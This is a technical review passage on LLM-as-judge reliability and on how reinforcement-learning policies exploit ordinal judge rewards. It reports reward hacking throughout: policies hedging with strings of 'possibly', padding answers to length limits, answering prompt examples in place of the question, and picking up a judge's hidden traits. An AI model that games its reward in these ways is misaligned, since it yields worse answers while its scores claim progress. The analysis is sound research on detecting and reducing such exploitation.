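| Judge | Spearman correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean absolute error (out of 70) |
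|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.802 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.881 | 0.926 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.838 | 0.725 | 7.1 |

Claude ranked the work best, but Gemini's marks were closer to people's. The three models gave an average mark of 72.2%, compared with 76.8% from people, and their marks varied less, with a standard deviation of 15.0 points against 21.8. Both differences lower kappa but needn't affect the ranking. Yeadon and colleagues don't give these figures for each model, but the differences were probably larger for Claude than for Gemini. If so, calibration could remove much of Gemini's lead in kappa. Claude's lead in correlation is small enough to be due to chance if it was calculated from 100 totals.

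A closer contest appears in Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a model that gives a probability to each permitted rating and writes no text. These are the results for 75 chatbot replies, each rated on several criteria:

| Judge | Exact match | Mean absolute error | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
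| Jev | 56.2% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.7% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.6% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5% | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Jev came last on the first two measures and first on the third. The gaps are small for a sample of this size, and part of the reversal may come from averaging the kappas over the criteria while pooling all the ratings for the other two measures.

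On HelpSteer2, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a rule that always predicts the same rating had an exact match of 60.0%, while the three language models had between 39.2% and 54.6%. A developer who looked only at exact match would therefore choose the constant rule over any of the models, even though its kappa is 0. The models' kappas were between 0.29 and 0.34, so they did provide some information about which answers were better.

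The same experiments include a real strict judge, Luna. On 258 essays by English learners, its ratings averaged 1.04 points below people's and matched them only 14.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.13. Yet its average rating for each essay had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the essay's overall human score. To compute exact match and kappa, Rao and Callison-Burch rounded people's mean ratings to whole numbers. They rounded up the 46.8% that fell halfway between two, which widened the gap between Luna's ratings and people's by about 0.23 points for those two measures.

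A low error can be equally misleading. Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays, and averaged the models' marks. Without help, these averages differed from people's marks by 13.42 out of 100. After the models saw five marked example scripts, the error fell to 3.16, less than half the typical difference between two human markers (6.84). But the Spearman correlation fell from 0.088 to 0.034, and kappa rose only from 0.019 to 0.066. The models had learned roughly where marks usually fall, and their marks now varied less than people's.

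The mean absolute error fell by more than 10 marks without any detectable improvement in telling good essays from bad ones. This doesn't prove that the models were bad at judging essays, because the human markers barely agreed with one another on the order either. Their average correlation was 0.054, so there was almost no shared ranking for a model to match.

Choosing the wrong measure can lead a developer to deploy a worse judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, used five commercial models to judge whether text was toxic. The usual approach is to reduce people's ratings to one correct label per item and pick the judge that agrees with those labels most often. The judge chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable rating.

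## What a policy can exploit in an ordinal judge

A judge can agree with people on a fixed set of answers and still provide a poor reward for training a policy. The policy keeps writing new answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more common, whether or not the ratings are accurate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise averages out over many answers but bias doesn't, and the paper defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training.

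### Small shifts as rewards

Suppose a judge assigns probabilities (.1, 0, .2, .6, .1) to the ratings 1 to 5. The expected score is 3.6 and the most likely rating is 4. If a more confident tone moves the .1 on rating 1 to rating 5, the expected score rises to 4.0, but the most likely rating is still 4. A policy therefore gains 0.4 by changing its tone if its reward is the expected score, and nothing if its reward is the most likely rating. Correcting an error that one reader in ten would have found serious could produce the same shift, and then the extra 0.4 would be deserved.

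The effect of a small change depends on how spread out the judge's distribution is. Suppose a change of style adds $\delta$ to the logit of rating 1, $2\delta$ to that of rating 2, and so on up the scale. For small $\delta$, the expected score rises at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\sum_k k\,p_k = \sum_k k^2 p_k - \Big(\sum_k k\,p_k\Big)^2$$

which is the variance of the distribution. In the example the variance is 1.04. If the .1 on rating 1 had been on rating 4 instead, the variance would be 0.29, and the same change of style would earn a little over a quarter as much. Stray probability on a distant rating makes an expected score easier to move.

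Using the most likely rating doesn't remove the problem. If a judge gives probability 0.46 to a rating of 4 and 0.44 to a rating of 5, moving 0.02 from 4 to 5 raises the expected score by only 0.02 but the most likely rating by a full point. Sampling a written rating doesn't help either, because the average of many sampled ratings approaches the expected score, so the policy has the same incentive with more noise.

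Many developers train policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which can magnify small differences in reward. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven answers score 3.6 and one scores 4.0, the standardised rewards are −0.38 and 2.65. They would be the same if the eighth had scored 3.604. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generators, calls this an "illusory advantage" and identifies it as a cause of reward hacking. If the reward were the judge's most likely rating, all eight answers could tie at 4, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

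### When a finer reward helps

Ties are a problem because answers have no effect on the model when every answer in their group gets the same reward. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. During training, the share of answers in tied groups rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy levelled off.

Graded rewards often work better than pass-or-fail ones. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a model rewarded for the share of tests its code passed scored 61.0 on a coding benchmark, compared with 59.2 for a model rewarded only when every test passed. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw boxes around objects in photographs. Models rewarded only when the overlap between their box and the correct one reached a pass mark did well near that mark but poorly at stricter ones, and more attempts per image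 didn't help. The model rewarded for the exact overlap kept improving.

In these two experiments the finer reward measured the goal itself, but a judge's finer reward also contains the judge's biases. In tests by Wang and colleagues, when Llama's most likely ratings for two answers tied, its expected score favoured the better answer 69% of the time and the worse answer or neither the other 31%.

A small pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared four ways of turning the probability behind a judge's yes-or-no verdict into a reward. The logarithm of the probability gave the largest gains in both mathematics and coding, and the verdict alone gave the smallest average gain, 7.3 points. The pilot ran each reward once, and the standard errors were about 2 points.

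Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with expected scores in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They trained a planner to write reasoning that a second, frozen model used to write code. Their reward model learned, with cross-entropy, to rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and the expected ratings made up half of its final score. The table shows the average success rate on four coding benchmarks.

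| Reward for the planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49% |
| Tests only | 52.28% |
| Tests and reward model's score | 51.55% |
| Tests and reward model's score, multiplied by measured benefit to the second model | 54.89% |

Adding only the score to the tests did slightly worse than using the tests alone. Han and colleagues explain that reasoning can be coherent and meet the criteria but still be too abstract or misleading to help. The score helped only when they multiplied it by how much the reasoning raised the second model's success rate. They did not compare the expected ratings with the most likely ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a coarser score would have done less harm.

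### Treating equally good answers as equal

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that reward models give different scores to equally good answers. Its example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic but −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. That was lower than the −18.8 it gave to Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer some correct answers to others for no good reason.

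The discriminative ability of a reward $r$ is the probability that it scores the better of two answers higher by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Its specificity is the probability that it scores two equally good answers within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

Their main theorem uses a simple model in which answers are either good or bad. The reward is higher for good answers by one step, plus noise spread evenly over half a step in either direction. A good answer then always scores above a bad one. With $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of a step,

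$$\text{discriminative ability} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \varepsilon(2 - \varepsilon)$$

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is highest at $\varepsilon = 2/3$, where they are 7/9 and 8/9 and their average is 5/6. If the reward is cut into two values exactly halfway between the good and bad answers, both properties equal 1. This two-valued reward has a larger advantage in ordinary GRPO, which has no tolerance ($\varepsilon = 0$). There, the raw reward has perfect discriminative ability but a specificity of 0, for an average of 1/2.

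The theorem depends on the cut being in the right place. If the cut falls in the middle of the good answers, it separates half of the pairs of equally good answers and fails to separate half of the good answers from the bad ones. With equal numbers of good pairs and bad pairs, the average is 0.63, well below the 5/6 that the raw reward can reach.

A judge's written ratings are also discretised, but the boundaries between them may not match real differences in quality. Suppose expected scores are spread evenly along the scale and a stylistic trick adds 0.05 to each. After rounding to whole ratings, one answer in twenty crosses a boundary and gains a full point, so the average gain is still 0.05. Rounding removes a small bias only when answers of equal quality cluster away from the boundaries.

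#### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

In practice nobody knows where the cuts belong, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of answers. They score each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The variation between the four scores indicates how uncertain the reward model is. The method then calculates the probability that each pair of answers has true scores within a chosen distance of each other. It sorts the answers into tiers so that this probability is high for every pair in a tier, and gives the tiers rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The extra scoring slowed training from 64 prompts a minute to 56.

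Four reward models were tested on the part of RewardBench 2 in which prompts can have several correct answers. For these figures, score gaps below 10% of the spread in scores for a prompt were ignored.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability: raw | Discriminative ability: grouped | Specificity: raw | Specificity: grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
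| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

Grouping raised specificity every time, but the tradeoff ranged from small to substantial. Splitting each prompt's scores at their median without estimating uncertainty reduced discriminative ability to between 66 and 68, so a coarse reward is not necessarily a good one.

#### Results of training on grouped scores

To test reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of answers. In most pairs, the preferred answer followed instructions correctly, and in the other 10% or 20%, it used hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw rewards first got better at following instructions, then got worse. In the 20% version, one policy's answer to a riddle deteriorated into a string of "possibly"s. Policies trained on grouped rewards hedged less and kept their ability to follow instructions.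 Clipping extreme rewards, a simpler remedy, worked well in the 10% version but failed badly in the 20% version.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with the four existing reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. Grouping was clearly better in ten of 24 comparisons, and they count none as significantly worse. These are the average scores over three runs on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the model scored 47.2 before training. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point.

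| Reward model | Weak KL penalty: raw | Weak KL penalty: grouped | Strong KL penalty: raw | Strong KL penalty: grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Grouping mainly limited harm. It helped most where the raw reward had damaged the model, and in three of those cases the model still scored below its starting point. It also didn't rule out failure, since in one of the three runs behind the 33.4, the policy began answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question.

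These experiments concern reward models that output one continuous number. None of them compares ordinal with nominal losses or uses a judge's rating distribution. The ordinal reward models of Afsharrad and colleagues also give each answer a continuous reward, which is what a policy would receive. Their thresholds divide up the difference between two answers' rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues describe these models as structurally identical to discretised ones, which is misleading for policy training.

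### Hard and soft ratings in policy training

The closest test of a 1 to 5 judge is in *Judging the Judges* (October 2026). Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical and scientific questions, with other language models rating each answer against a list of criteria. The paper calls the judge's written rating "hard" and its expected score "soft".

With two judges, their soft reward is a weighted average of the expected scores. Each judge's weight is its confidence,

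$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance of its rating distribution}}$$

This weight is sensitive to distance, because probability on ratings far from the mean adds more variance than probability on ratings near it. The weight also changes how much the policy can gain from the more confident tone in the opening example, which raises the judge's expected score from 3.6 to 4.0 and its weight from 0.49 to 0.71. If a second judge is certain of 5, the combined reward rises by only 0.04, because the first judge, the less generous of the two, gains influence. If the second judge is certain of 3, the reward rises by 0.22, slightly more than the 0.20 from a plain average. A policy can therefore gain by making the more generous judge more certain.

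A second mechanism handles disagreement between judges. If their ratings differ by more than a set limit (1.2 points in the medical experiments), the method replaces the answer's reward with the average of the rest of its group, so the answer has no effect on training. This rule, too, depends on the distance between ratings. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a related idea, reducing the influence of scores that a second assessment of the same answer doesn't support.

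The table gives the results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. The untrained policy scored .257.

| Judges | Ratings | Disagreements dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (best single judge) | Hard | – | .339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Hard | No | .307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Hard | Yes | .347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Hard | Yes | .295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Soft | No | .330 |
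| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Soft | Yes | .364 |

Soft ratings alone did slightly worse than the best single judge. With disagreements dropped, switching from hard to soft ratings raised the score from .295 to .364. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best single judge scored .406. Soft ratings scored .372 alone and .412 with disagreements dropped, but the difference between .412 and .406 was not significant over five training runs.

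The 6.9-point gain from soft ratings is uncertain for two reasons. Liu and colleagues describe a ten-point scale as standard for hard ratings and a five-point scale as standard for soft ones, so the scale may have changed along with the type of rating. The two scores may also come from different tests. Some of the paper's ablations use a 1,000-prompt subset, on which the best soft method scored .336. If the hard score of .295 comes from that subset, the gain is 4.1 points.

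Training also seems to be unstable. On the same subset, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored .314 with no answers dropped, .273 with 2% dropped and .330 with 5% dropped. Chance differences between training runs are a likelier explanation than the dropping itself, since it is hard to see why dropping 2% would do so much damage and dropping 5% would help. The confidence intervals don't include differences between runs because they are based on resampling the test prompts.

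In one ablation, Liu and colleagues replaced a distance-sensitive measure of confidence with a nominal one, weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely rating regardless of where the remaining probability lay. The score fell from .336 to .214, below the untrained model's .266. This is weaker evidence for taking account of distance than it looks, because the two rewards are often nearly identical. In the example with a second judge certain of 3, they are 3.20 and 3.23 before the change of tone. Repeated runs would show whether such small differences caused the drop.

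Hard ratings didn't prevent exploitation in the same study. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the only judge, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. The figure was 76% with DeepSeek and 43% with GPT-4o-mini. A length penalty cut the GPT-4o-mini figure to 0.2% and raised the score slightly. If a judge consistently favours long answers, its whole-number ratings will favour them too.

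### Traits hidden in a judge's scores

A judge can also pass on preferences unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small student models to write lists of invented words or numbers, using a judge that had been prompted or fine-tuned to favor a particular animal, such as sloths. The students never saw anything the judge wrote, and the rules for valid lists excluded the animals' names.

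For each comparison, two students started from the same weights and trained for 80 steps with judges that preferred different animals. Kim and Choi then measured how far each student had moved towards its own judge's animal. Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effect was small even in those 17, where the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the students by about 7% on average. Changes in the animals that students named in sampled answers were rarer, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

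The judge's reward here was the log-likelihood that the judge model assigned to the student's list, which is a continuous number rather than a rating. The part of this reward that differed between the two judges was only a few per cent of its variance, yet removing it stopped the transfer in both combinations where Kim and Choi tried this.

They also tested whether the exact sizes of the scores mattered. In two combinations, they replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values from −3.5 to 3.5 according to rank.

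| Combination | Transfer with original scores | Transfer with ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge, invented words | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Prompted judge, numbers | 0.089 | 0.095 |

Neither difference was significant, so the order of the scores was enough to carry the trait. This test suggests that the spacing between scores isn't needed, whereas Kim and Choi say in their discussion that standardisation fails as a safeguard because it keeps that spacing.

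Ranks still separate answers with different scores, so they are not coarser in the relevant sense. None of Kim and Choi's reward tests sorts the scores into a few ratings. Coarser ratings would create ties, and a weak preference would seldom change an answer's rating. But any change would be a full step, so the rounding argument above applies and the trait might still get through, though more slowly. Changing the judge did weaken the transfer. When the judge was built on a larger model or one from another family, transfer was not established for any individual combination.

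The same thing happened with less innocent traits. A judge that was prompted to value harshness, and that scored only lists of invented words, made one student describe itself as harsher. The choices implied by the student's probabilities changed by at most one percentage point. An ordinal loss wouldn't obviously prevent this, because it brings a judge's ratings closer to people's on answers that people have rated, and doesn't control which of two meaningless lists the judge prefers.

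### Would an ordinal loss make a judge harder to exploit?

The argument for ordinal losses starts with the probability a judge puts on ratings far from the correct one, which a policy can exploit. Judges A and B from the first section had the same cross-entropy, but B put .40 on a rating of 1 and A put only .05 there. By moving that probability to 5, a policy could raise B's expected score by up to 1.6 points, but A's by only 0.2. The variances of the two distributions are 2.13 for B and 1.15 for A, so a slight change of style also shifts B's expected score almost twice as much. The ranked probability score (RPS) penalises B much more than A, so training on it should produce fewer judges like B.

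There is little evidence that training a judge on the ranked probability score (RPS) reduces the probability it puts on distant ratings in practice. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, training on the RPS improved the main judge's average RPS by only 0.002 compared with cross-entropy. Because the RPS is especially sensitive to probability on distant ratings, the judge trained with cross-entropy probably put little more probability there. The difference could still be larger on the unusual answers that a policy finds during training than on ordinary answers, but nobody has measured this.

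An ordinal loss such as squared error might train a judge to rate most answers near the middle when it can't tell good ones from bad ones. On a 1-to-5 scale, a score of 3 is never more than two points off, so middle ratings keep the error down. The reward would then barely change when the policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can learn slowly from a reward model whose scores vary little across the policy's answers, even when it would learn quickly from another one.

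This objection applies to a penalty on the average squared distance, which favours middle ratings. It doesn't apply to expected absolute error, which rewards false certainty. It is also weak against the RPS, because the RPS and cross-entropy are both strictly proper and so lead to the same expected score, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

How the scores shrink also matters. If every difference between rewards halves, and training uses a KL penalty without standardisation, this has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and the developer can correct it by changing one setting. GRPO's standardisation cancels the shrinkage automatically. Uneven shrinkage is more dangerous. Suppose differences in quality give the rewards in a group a standard deviation of 0.8, and unrelated differences in style give them one of 0.2. Style then accounts for 6% of the variance. If the judge starts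 to rate quality more cautiously, halving the standard deviation from quality to 0.4, but responds to style as before, style accounts for 20%. After standardisation, the policy receives an equally strong but more biased reward. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the source of the variance matters more than its size.

A similar trade-off applies to ties. Zhang and colleagues used a finer reward to break ties when training a judge on known labels, so every extra distinction came from a comparison with the correct rating. Policy training has no such labels, and some of the distinctions a policy would gain from a finer reward are the judge's mistakes.

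### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained matched judges with ordinal and nominal losses and then trained a policy against each. Lyu and colleagues trained matched judges but no policy. Afsharrad and colleagues compared losses for reward models but measured only how well the models chose between existing answers. Han and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, trained policies but didn't vary the judge's training loss.

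Such an experiment would need judges built from the same base model, with the same training procedure and the same separate human ratings. It would need at least three losses, all applied to unsmoothed votes: cross-entropy, the Brier score and the RPS. Comparing the Brier score with the RPS would isolate the effect of order.

Each judge would then reward policies in two ways, with its most likely rating and with its expected score. If the stray-probability argument is right, the RPS judge's advantage will be larger with the expected score, because small amounts of probability on distant ratings rarely change the most likely rating. The rewards should also have the same spread at the start, because their size can be an accident of training. Afsharrad and colleagues show that their ordinal losses can keep falling as rewards and thresholds grow together, unless a further penalty limits that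 growth.

The policies should start from the same weights and use the same prompts. One judge may move its policy faster than another, so the researchers should save each policy at several points and compare policies that have moved equally far from the start, rather than policies trained for the same number of steps. People who don't know which judge was used would then rate the answers on the judge's scale. Exploitation would show up as a judge's average score rising faster than people's ratings. Planting a known but harmless bias in some of the training data, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with hedging, would give a second measure that doesn't depend on human raters.

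The experiment would need many training runs because the differences may be small. If repeated runs with one loss produce average human ratings with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it takes about 16 runs with each of two losses to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between them. Those runs should use several separately trained judges for each loss, because a single judge could happen to be unusually easy or hard to exploit. Testing three losses with two kinds of reward would require almost 100 policies, though small models would be enough for a first test.
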